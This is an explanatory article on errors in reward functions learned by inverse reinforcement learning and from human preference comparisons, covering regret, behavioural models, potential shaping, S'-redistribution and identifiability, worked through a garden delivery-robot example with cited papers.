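# Errors in Reward Functions Learned from Demonstrations and from Preferences

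## How is a reward function learned from demonstrations, and how from preferences?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use evidence of what people want to infer a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour with numbers. Engineers use it when they cannot write the rule by hand, which is often the case. Nobody has a formula for considerate driving, for example. Two kinds of evidence are common, demonstrations and comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations of behaviour, such as recorded car journeys. Preference-based reward learning uses comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. Both methods produce a learned reward, which may differ from the true reward, the function that expresses what people want. The differences matter because a computer will then optimise the learned reward instead of the true one.

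### Rewards, policies and regret

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a garden gate to a charging dock. It can drive across a flowerbed, which takes two steps, or follow the path round it, which takes three. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, treats such a task as a Markov decision process. The robot is always in one of five states: at the gate, in the flowerbed, on the first or second stretch of path, or at the dock. In each state it takes an action, which leads to a next state. In this example the action fully determines the next state, but in general the result can be partly random, because wheels slip, for instance. A state, an action and the next state together make a transition, and the reward function assigns a number to every transition. Here the true reward is 10 for arriving at the dock, −5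 for entering the flowerbed and 0 for anything else.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $t$ counts the steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, crossing the flowerbed has a return of −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. Going round has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

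A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. In this example, the optimal policy is to go round. Now suppose the learned reward includes the 10 for the dock but omits the penalty for the flowerbed. Under that reward, crossing is worth 9 and going round 8.1, so a robot that optimises it will cross. The robot's regret is the true return it loses by following a policy optimised for the learned reward instead of the true one. Crossing has a true return of 4 and going round has 8.1, so the regret is 4.1. A learned reward can have many wrong values and still cause no regret, provided the robot still goes round. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the same quantity as the loss for planning with a learned reward, and allows the planning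 environment to work differently from the one that produced the data.

### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Someone with demonstrations could skip the reward function and train a policy to imitate them directly. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell in arguing that a reward transfers better than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless without changing the reward. If the gardener opens a second gate on the far side, a policy copied from runs that began at the first gate has no instructions for starting there, but a robot with the right reward function can plan a new route.

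A robot that copies its demonstrator also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose the gardener steers the robot by remote control and carelessly takes it across the flowerbed in 11 runs out of 100. A faithful copy does the same, whereas a robot that works out what the gardener was trying to do never crosses the flowerbed. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, tested this on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller built for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five poor flights of 100 time steps each. From these they inferred a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) and computed the best controller for it. That controller did better on the original cost function than the flights it had learned from. Their guarantee that it does at least as well requires the cost to be quadratic, which suits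 hovering but few other tasks.

Both advantages depend on the learned reward being right in situations that the demonstrations do not show, and good imitation is weak evidence that it is. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

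### From demonstrations to a reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising. The observer knows everything about the decision process except the reward function, and is given the agent's optimal behaviour, either as a complete policy or, more realistically, as a finite set of recorded runs. Ng and Russell first characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are many, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that favours a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible, and found that linear programming could solve the resulting problem efficiently.

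Inferring a person's reward function from what they do requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule linking the two. Three such models are commonly used. Let $Q_\star(s,a)$ be the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $V_\star(s)$ be the value of the best action in $s$. The advantage $A_\star(s,a) = Q_\star(s,a) - V_\star(s)$ is zero for a best action and negative for the rest. At the garden gate, crossing has an advantage of −4.1.

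Ng and Russell's demonstrator is optimal, and takes an action only if its advantage is zero:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; A_\star(s,a) = 0.$$

One careless run across the flowerbed contradicts this model, unless the reward function makes crossing as good as going round. Ramachandran and Amir, who in 2007 recast IRL as inferring a probability distribution over reward functions, used a more forgiving demonstrator, now called Boltzmann-rational:

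$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta A_\star(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta A_\star(s,a'))}.$$

The demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The number $\beta$ sets how much rarer. When $\beta$ is near zero, the demonstrator acts almost at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the demonstrator's behavior approaches optimal. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives an 11% chance of crossing the flowerbed, which matches the gardener's record.

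The maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. Its formula has the same shape but a different $Q$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a'))},$$

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,S') + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(S',a'))\Big].$$

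The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum over the next actions, and it grows with both the number of good options and their quality. In the garden there is nothing left to choose after the gate, so the MCE demonstrator crosses 11% of the time, as the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator does. If the first stretch of path has two equally good lanes, the MCE demonstrator's figure drops to about 6%, while the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's stays at 11%. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) makes the same point with an example in which three equally good roads connect two places and two of the roads share their first turning. A Boltzmann-type driver takes the separate road half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, while a maximum-entropy driver takes each road a third of the time.

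*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes how an algorithm fits a reward under this last model. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of relevant features of the task. In the garden, these could be "enters the flowerbed" and "arrives at the dock". The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, such as zero for both, and works backwards from the end of the task to find how an MCE demonstrator with those weights would act. It then compares how often each feature occurs in the simulated runs and in the recorded ones. With zero weights, the simulated demonstrator enters the flowerbed half the time and the gardener 11 times in 100, so the algorithm lowers the flowerbed's weight. It repeats these steps until the frequencies match. When the reward is a weighted sum, this procedure also finds the weights that make the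 recorded behaviour most probable. Maximising that probability can fit a reward computed by a neural network too, although the argument from matching features no longer applies.

Running this on the gardener's 100 runs, starting from zero weights, gives about −2.1 for the flowerbed and −0.2 for the dock. These weights reproduce the 11% exactly, but the dock's weight has the wrong sign, because every run ends at the dock and the data don't show what the gardener would give up to get there. If the robot could also wait at the gate for ever, a policy optimised for this reward would do so, with a regret of 8.1.

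The word "causal" in the name matters when outcomes are random. A person chooses an action before knowing its outcome, so later states must not influence earlier actions in the model. When nothing is random, the MCE model reduces to a simpler one that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in 2008, in which the probability of a whole run is proportional to the exponential of its return. Gleave and Toyer warn against using that formula in random environments, because it treats the demonstrator as able to choose lucky outcomes and so implies that the demonstrator is risk-seeking.

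The 2008 work applied the simpler model to over 100,000 miles of GPS-tracked driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. After the model was fitted to a fifth of the usable trips, its most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for a Boltzmann-type model and 72.4% for the fastest route. These figures measure only how well each method predicts routes, because no one has the drivers' true reward to compare with the learned one.

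### From comparisons to a reward

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. A robot with many joints and a body unlike ours is hard to steer by hand, but people can easily see whether it has done a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed such cases in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by learning rewards from people's comparisons of behaviour. They used one neural network for the policy and others for the reward.

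The policy, which is random at first, acts in the environment. The algorithm cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two of them side by side. The person picks one, calls them equally good, or says they cannot be compared, in which case the pair is thrown away. To learn from the answers the team needed a behavioural model for choices, and took the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ for the rewards that the current learned reward gives to the two clips, each summed without discounting. Then the probability that the person prefers the first is

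$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(\hat R_1)}{\exp(\hat R_1) + \exp(\hat R_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2))}.$$

Chess ratings use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Suppose one clip shows the robot taking the path to the dock, for a total reward of 10, and the other shows it crossing the flowerbed and stopping at the dock, for a total reward of 5. The model puts the probability of choosing the path clip at $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%.

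The algorithm then adjusts the reward network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a clear choice, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer. If the person chooses the path, the loss is 0.007. If they choose the flowerbed, it is 5.0, and the fit shifts towards a higher reward for flowerbeds. A single accidental answer could therefore seriously distort the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the question. This lowers the predicted probability of choosing the path from 99.3% to 94.4% and limits the loss from any answer to about 3.

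Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy on the learned reward, and the improved policy supplies new clips. All of these steps run at the same time. The team averaged several reward networks and preferred to ask about pairs on which the networks disagreed, though choosing pairs this way made the results worse in some tasks. On eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 human answers per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward. The backflip took 900 answers and less than an hour of a person's time.

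In both the Bradley-Terry model and the 2008 maximum-entropy model, the probability of a choice grows exponentially with return. The demonstrator chooses among all the runs that the environment allows, while the person comparing clips chooses between two that the algorithm has picked. This gives the algorithm some control over the information it gets. A single comparison between a clip of the robot waiting at the gate and a clip of it reaching the dock would have corrected the sign that was still wrong after the gardener's 100 runs. Gleave and Toyer make the general point, and add that comparisons require more mental effort from the person.

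### Known rewards and synthetic labellers

To measure how far a learned reward is from the true one, or how much regret it causes, a researcher needs the true reward as a function that a computer can evaluate, and nobody has such a function for a human wish. Most experiments therefore start from a task whose reward function is already written down, such as a video game's score, and hide it from the learning algorithm. The researcher uses the hidden function to generate the data and later to evaluate the learned reward. For demonstrations, the researcher trains a policy on the true reward and records its behavior, perhaps with noise, as in the helicopter test. For preferences, a short program called a synthetic labeller replaces the person. The one in Christiano and colleagues' experiments always chose the clip with the higher true reward and declared a tie when the two were equal. Such a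 labeller costs almost nothing and can run indefinitely, and it rules out human error as the reason if the learned reward is wrong.

The synthetic labeller is also more reliable than the Bradley-Terry model implies. For clips worth 5.0 and 5.1, the model gives the second clip a 52.5% chance of being preferred, but the synthetic labeller picks it every time. The model fits real people even less well. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), which follows the same procedure with human or synthetic labellers, calls Bradley-Terry an approximate model of human data. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, fits its rewards without information about the kind or degree of a labeller's irrationality, and warns that this could lead to poor inference.

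Christiano and colleagues used both human and synthetic labellers, so their results give some idea of what a synthetic labeller leaves out. On the robotics tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, they did about as well or slightly worse, which the team attributed to possible mistakes, disagreements between contractors and the uneven pace of their work. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The team also removed penalties for large motor forces from the original robotics rewards before starting, because people cannot see those forces on video.

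Human feedback sometimes worked better. Contractors who were told to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright taught it to walk better than the synthetic labeller did. In the driving game Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy trained on their answers beat one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score.

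## When do two different reward functions ask for the same behaviour?

Euclidean distance can be a badly misleading guide to whether a learned reward and the true one lead to the same behaviour. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two rewards over all transitions. Suppose a learned reward doubles every number in the garden, giving 20 for arriving at the dock and −10 for entering the flowerbed. A robot that optimises this reward still goes round the flowerbed, yet the reward's distance from the true one is 15, the same as that of a reward of zero everywhere. Conversely, the true reward divided by 1,000 is only 0.03 from its own negative, but a robot that optimises the first goes round the flowerbed and a robot that optimises the second crosses it. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) reject Euclidean distance for both reasons in *STARC*.

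Comparing how two reward functions rank policies is more useful than comparing the rewards they assign. A reward function gives every policy $\pi$ an expected return $J(\pi)$, and these returns rank all policies from best to worst. Some changes to a reward function alter many of the rewards without changing this ranking.

### Scaling and shaping

Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and therefore every return, by the same positive constant $c$. This leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas a negative constant would reverse it.

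Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, its potential, and add a discounted difference of potentials to each reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra terms along a run of $T$ steps:

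$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the run never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, and so does the last term. If the run ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) specifies. In both cases, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. A policy doesn't affect where the robot starts, so all policies gain or lose the same amount.

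Take a chain of three states, $s_0$, $s_1$ and a goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. The first step earns 0 and the second earns 1, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Give the states potentials of 2, 5 and 0. The shaped rewards are

$$s_0 \to s_1:\quad 0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 2.5$$

$$s_1 \to \text{goal}:\quad 1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 5 = -4$$

and the return is 2.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −1.1. It has moved by −2, which is exactly minus the potential of $s_0$. Someone who read only the shaped numbers might conclude that the designer wanted the robot to stay away from the goal, although nothing about the task has changed. Shaping moves reward to earlier or later steps and settles the account along the way.

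Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force such as gravity. The energy needed to carry a load up a hill depends on the heights of the bottom and the top, not on the route. They also prove the converse, that a reward function consists entirely of potential shaping if it gives the same return to all endless runs that share a starting state.

The condition on final states is easy to break by accident. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward is shaping with a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best. But the garden task ends at the dock, and subtracting 6 from every reward in it lowers the return for crossing from 4 to −7.4 and the return for going round from 8.1 to −8.2. The robot now crosses the flowerbed because that route is one step shorter.

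The term "shaping" comes from animal training. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 guided animals towards complex behaviour through simpler steps, and credit Porteus with a 1975 result similar to the 1999 theorem. Engineers similarly add rewards for progress to help a program learn faster, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot can reverse on the path, and its designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move from the first stretch to the second. Driving to the dock now has a return of 10.8, but shuttling back and forth for ever has a return of 14.2. To give the same bonus through a potential, the designer would set the second stretch's potential to 3.33. Reversing would then carry a penalty of 3.33, and the discounted total of bonus and penalty for a round trip would be 3 − 0.9 × 3.33 = 0. Ng and colleagues found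 that some well-known bugs of this kind came from bonuses that were not differences of potentials.

They also proved that potential shaping is the only safe addition if nothing more is known about the task. Any other added term changes the optimal policies for some reward function and some dynamics (the rule that determines which state follows each action). Jenner and colleagues later showed that this holds even if certain transitions are known to be impossible, as long as the agent might be able to control which of the remaining ones occurs.

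Shaping leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged under any dynamics, but only with the discount factor used in its formula. Suppose the flowerbed has a potential of 50 and every other state has 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, entering the flowerbed earns 40, leaving it for the dock earns −40, and the return for crossing is still 4. If the discount factor drops to 0.8 and the rewards are not recomputed, crossing is worth 40 − 32 = 8, which is more than the 6.4 for going round. Under the original rewards, crossing would be worth only 3.

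### Moving reward between chance outcomes

When an action can have several outcomes, there is another way to change the numbers without changing the ranking. Suppose rain has made the path slippery. A robot that takes the path from the gate reaches the first stretch 80% of the time and slides into the flowerbed 20% of the time. The true rewards for those outcomes are 0 and −5, which average −1. Rewards of −2 for reaching the path and 3 for sliding into the flowerbed also average −1. Skalse and colleagues, who introduced this kind of change in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, call it S'-redistribution, after the symbol $S'$ for the random next state. Two reward functions differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state and action,

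$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big].$$

While the dynamics stay fixed, this is harmless. The expected return of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} w_\pi(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')\big],$$

where $w_\pi(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions counting for less. These counts depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the rewards, and S'-redistribution leaves the expectations as they were. Single runs do change, since a robot that slides now collects 3 instead of losing 5, but the average over many runs does not. A transition that never happens contributes nothing to the average, so its reward can be anything at all.

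The two reward functions give the path different returns when the dynamics change. If the path dries out and the robot stops sliding, taking the path earns 0 under the true reward and −2 under the altered one. If the path freezes and the robot slides half the time, it earns −2.5 and 0.5 respectively.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two reward functions that are equivalent on a slippery grid but become opposites when the grid is not slippery. On the slippery grid, choosing "right" moves the agent straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. The first reward function gives 1 for each of those rightward moves, −1 for each leftward move and 0 for moving straight up or down. The second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward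 diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. Choosing "right" gives an average reward of 1 under both, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Without the slipping, choosing "right" gives 1 under the first function and −1 under the second, so an agent that optimises the second goes left.

Such a mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action's outcomes in some state have different probabilities in the new environment, S'-redistribution can give that action any expected reward there without changing its expected reward in the old one. Suppose the robot's chance of sliding falls from 20% to 10%. Rewards of 201 for staying on the path and −809 for sliding average −1 in the old conditions, as the true rewards do, but 100 in the new ones. This is a worst case, and a small change in the dynamics produces a large error only when the rewards are extreme. Data from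 the old environment cannot rule out such rewards, though an algorithm that favours small or simple rewards may never arrive at them.

One way to rule out S'-redistribution is to let the reward depend only on the state and the action, so that reward can't be moved between outcomes. This assumes that the true reward ignores outcomes too, which may be false. The gardener, for example, objects to tyre marks in the flowerbed, whatever the robot was trying to do.

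### When do two rewards rank every policy alike?

Positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution all preserve the ranking of policies, and nothing else does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when these transformations, in any order, turn one into the other. In a single formula, there must be a positive constant $c$ and a potential $\Phi$ such that, for every state and action,

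$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[c\,R_1(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Phi(S') - \Phi(s)\big].$$

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

The harder half of the proof shows that no other transformation works. Their 2024 paper represents each policy by a list of how often it makes each transition, again counting later occurrences less. The expected return is then a weighted sum of the entries, with the rewards as weights. Two reward functions can rank all policies the same way only if the expected returns under one are a positive multiple of those under the other, plus a constant. The transformations in the theorem cover every way this can happen.

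With five states and two actions in each, a reward function consists of 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 numbers. S'-redistribution can vary them in 40 independent ways and potential shaping in five more. Only the remaining five dimensions can affect the ranking, and one of those is the overall scale. Euclidean distance counts differences in all 50. EPIC, a distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), therefore removes shaping and scale before comparing reward functions.

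Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to compare reward functions in a way that remains valid when the environment changes, so it does not remove S'-redistribution. They treat two reward functions as equivalent only if they differ by positive scaling and potential shaping. With the states, actions and discount factor fixed, such functions have the same optimal policies under any dynamics and from any starting point.

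### The same best policy or the same ranking?

Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. Suppose the robot in the dry garden can also wait at the gate for ever, with a return of 0. Under the true reward, going round has a return of 8.1 and crossing has a return of 4. If a learned reward sets the penalty for the flowerbed at −20 instead of −5, the return from going round is still 8.1, but the return from crossing drops to −11, below that of waiting. A robot that optimises the learned reward still goes round, so it has no regret.

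Far more changes are allowed if only the optimal policies have to stay the same. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which ones. Choose any new value $\psi(s)$ for each state, then set the rewards so that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. The optimal actions must reach the new value exactly, while the rest can fall short by any amount. In the garden, the penalty for the flowerbed could be a million.

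Errors of this kind don't affect the agent's behaviour until the best option becomes unavailable. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, then goes to C, the user's last choice. Similarly, if a fallen tree blocks the garden path, the robot with the −20 penalty will wait at the gate forever, with a regret of 4, although the gardener would rather have it cross.

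The lower part of the ranking can matter even if the environment doesn't change, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. A robot that never discovers the path during training has to choose between crossing and waiting, and with the −20 penalty it will learn to wait.

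## What could each kind of data reveal in unlimited amounts?

More demonstrations or answers would remove some errors in a learned reward. Others would remain however much data was collected, because two different reward functions can lead a demonstrator to behave identically or a labeller to give identical answers. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward function. It matters when choosing between demonstrations and comparisons, because a better algorithm cannot recover information that the data don't contain.

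### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into data. For a demonstrator, $f(R)$ is the policy they would follow if their reward function were $R$. For a person comparing clips, it is the probability of each answer to each comparison. With unlimited data, an algorithm can find a reward function $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R_\star)$, where $R_\star$ is the true reward. If several reward functions satisfy this equation, the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

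The feasible set contains every reward function consistent with the data. Lazzati and Metelli define it for several kinds of evidence. If the evidence is an optimal demonstrator's policy, the set contains every reward function under which no policy has a higher expected return than the demonstrator's. If the evidence is one error-free answer that the second of two runs is at least as good as the first, the set contains every reward function that gives the second run at least as high a return. Further evidence can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the set and treat it as the true one.

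Whether this is safe depends on what the learned reward is for. Let $g(R)$ be whatever somebody wants to compute from the reward function, such as its optimal policies in a particular environment. The ambiguity is harmless if reward functions that produce the same data always lead to the same result:

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

If the data do not determine the scale of the reward, a robot that simply optimises the learned reward will still behave correctly. But the data are inadequate for an engineer who wants to subtract the cost of electricity from the learned reward, because doing so requires knowing the scale.

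In this framework, data computed from an intermediate quantity are at least as ambiguous about the reward function as that quantity is. Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) demonstrators all choose actions by their $Q$-values, which depend on the reward function only through the expected reward of each state and action. S'-redistribution does not change those expected rewards, so these demonstrators' behaviour cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by it. On the slippery path, rewards of 0 for staying on the path and −5 for sliding off it lead to the same behaviour as rewards of −2 and 3, however many demonstrations are observed.

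### Demonstrations

An optimal demonstrator reveals only which actions are best in each state, so the feasible set contains every reward function with the same best actions. Skalse and colleagues assume here that when several actions are tied for best, the demonstrator takes each of them at least occasionally. Without that assumption, an action the demonstrator never takes might be as good as the ones it does.

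Recorded runs reveal even less than the complete policy, because an optimal demonstrator may never visit some states. The reward in those states can be almost anything, as long as going there doesn't become worthwhile. In the dry garden, an algorithm given only runs along the path could assign a reward of 1,000 to the step from the flowerbed to the dock, provided it set the penalty for entering the flowerbed above 891.9 to keep the value of crossing below the 8.1 for going round.

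A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more. The Boltzmann-rational model ties the frequency of each mistake to its cost, and one can run the formula backwards. If $a_\star$ is the action that the demonstrator takes most often in state $s$, then

$$A_\star(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a_\star \mid s)}.$$

Over unlimited runs with $\beta = 0.5$, the gardener crosses the flowerbed 11.4% of the time and goes round it the other 88.6%. The logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies is −2.05, and dividing it by 0.5 gives −4.1, the exact advantage of crossing.

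However, many reward functions share that advantage. Suppose entering the flowerbed earns −4.1 and everything else, including arrival at the dock, earns 0. Going round is then worth 0 and crossing is worth −4.1, the same gap as between 8.1 and 4. This reward function is the true one with shaping added, using potentials of 8.1 at the gate, 9 and 10 along the path, 10 in the flowerbed and 0 at the dock. No number of runs can show that the gardener wants the robot to reach the dock, so the weight that had the wrong sign after 100 runs could still have it after a million.

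Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Shaping doesn't change an MCE policy because it lowers every soft $Q$-value in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the action probabilities depend only on the differences between those values. Both demonstrators take every action with some probability, so their runs eventually visit every reachable state and reveal as much as the policy does about every reachable transition.

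Since shaping and S'-redistribution preserve the ranking of policies in the environment that produced the data, a noisy demonstrator of a known type reveals the whole ranking, whereas a perfect one reveals only which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate show that in every environment except one with a single state and two actions, some reward functions share the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

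Economists have met the same limit in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who make a series of decisions with later consequences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results from 1993 onwards, and gives the set of reward functions that would lead to the same observed choices as

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(S')\big] - h(s),$$

where $h$ can be any function of the state. This is potential shaping averaged over the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the theorem to an economics paper by Magnac and Thesmar from 2002 and a machine-learning paper by Cao and colleagues from 2021, and stresses that it holds however rich the data are.

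### Comparisons

In theory, noisy comparisons of clips leave almost nothing open. Suppose that a labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model with a known $\beta$, and that the clips can have any length, including zero. Let $p$ be the probability that the labeller prefers a clip of a single transition to an empty clip. The empty clip has a return of 0, so

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

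If $\beta = 1$ and a labeller prefers watching the robot enter the flowerbed to watching nothing in only 0.67% of trials, the labeller assigns that step a reward of −5. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such data determine the exact reward of every possible transition, but not the rewards of impossible ones.

They also say this result depends on very flexible questions, and few people could give a sensible answer about an empty clip. If both clips always have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward changes no answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as fixing a reward only up to an added constant. In a task that ends, such as the garden, this constant can change which route is best.

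Comparisons of whole runs cannot detect some shaping. If every starting state has the same potential, shaping changes every return by the same amount, so the answers stay the same. If two starting states have different potentials, comparing runs that start in one with runs that start in the other will reveal the shaping. The garden has only one starting state, so a labeller who sees whole runs gives the same answers under the true reward as under the reward with a penalty of 4.1 for the flowerbed and nothing for the dock. Comparisons of clips would distinguish the two rewards. With $\beta = 1$, a labeller with the true reward has a 99.995% chance of preferring a clip of the robot reaching the dock to a clip of it moving along the path, while a labeller with the other reward has no preference.

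Both kinds of comparison can expose S'-redistribution, which demonstrations never do. A demonstrator chooses an action before knowing its outcome, but a labeller judges outcomes. Under the true rewards for the slippery path, the labeller prefers a clip in which the robot stays on the path to one in which it slides into the flowerbed. Under rewards of −2 and 3, the labeller would prefer the clip in which it slides.

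### Why error-free answers reveal less

A labeller who makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does, because mistakes become more common as the two options become closer in value. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how large the difference is, while error-free answers show only which option is better.

Suppose three destinations, A, B and C, are worth 3, 2 and 0. A perfect labeller prefers A to B and B to C, and would give the same answers if B were worth 1. The difference matters to a robot that can either go straight to B or take a bus that ends at A or C with equal probability. The bus is worth 1.5 on average, so the robot should go to B if B is worth 2 and take the bus if B is worth 1. The answers of a Bradley-Terry labeller with $\beta = 1$ would distinguish the two cases, because it prefers B to C 88.1% of the time in the first and 73.1% in the second.

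How much of the reward function a perfect labeller can reveal depends on the environment. In some environments, comparing clips of different lengths can reveal the ratio between rewards. Suppose one action earns 1 per step, another earns 1.9, and the discount factor is 0.9. One step of the second is then worth as much as two steps of the first, so a labeller who declares a tie between them reveals the ratio. Other environments allow no such comparison. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which a single rewarded step leads to a state that earns nothing for ever. There, error-free answers show that the reward for that step is positive, but not how large it is.

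Questions about gambles can reveal how much more someone values one outcome than another, even if the person makes no mistakes. Someone who values destinations A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0 will be indifferent between going to B and taking a bus that reaches A with probability 2/3 and C otherwise. This places B's value two-thirds of the way from C's to A's. Skalse and colleagues show that consistent preferences between gambles over whole runs determine the reward except for positive scaling and the shaping that noisy comparisons of runs also leave undetermined.

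The extra information in noisy answers is only as good as the assumed link between mistakes and reward. Many other kinds of noise lack this property, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets the labeller's attention vary between questions, and lets the labeller lean towards one option by default. The logarithm of the odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ is then

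$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j),$$

where $v$ is the reward, $\beta_{ij}$ the attention and $\eta_{ij}$ the default. If B beats C 88.1% of the time, the log-odds are 2. That could mean a difference of 2 in reward with attention of 1, a difference of 1 with attention of 2, or no difference and a habit of picking B. For any reward function at all, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly, so more answers of the same kind cannot help.

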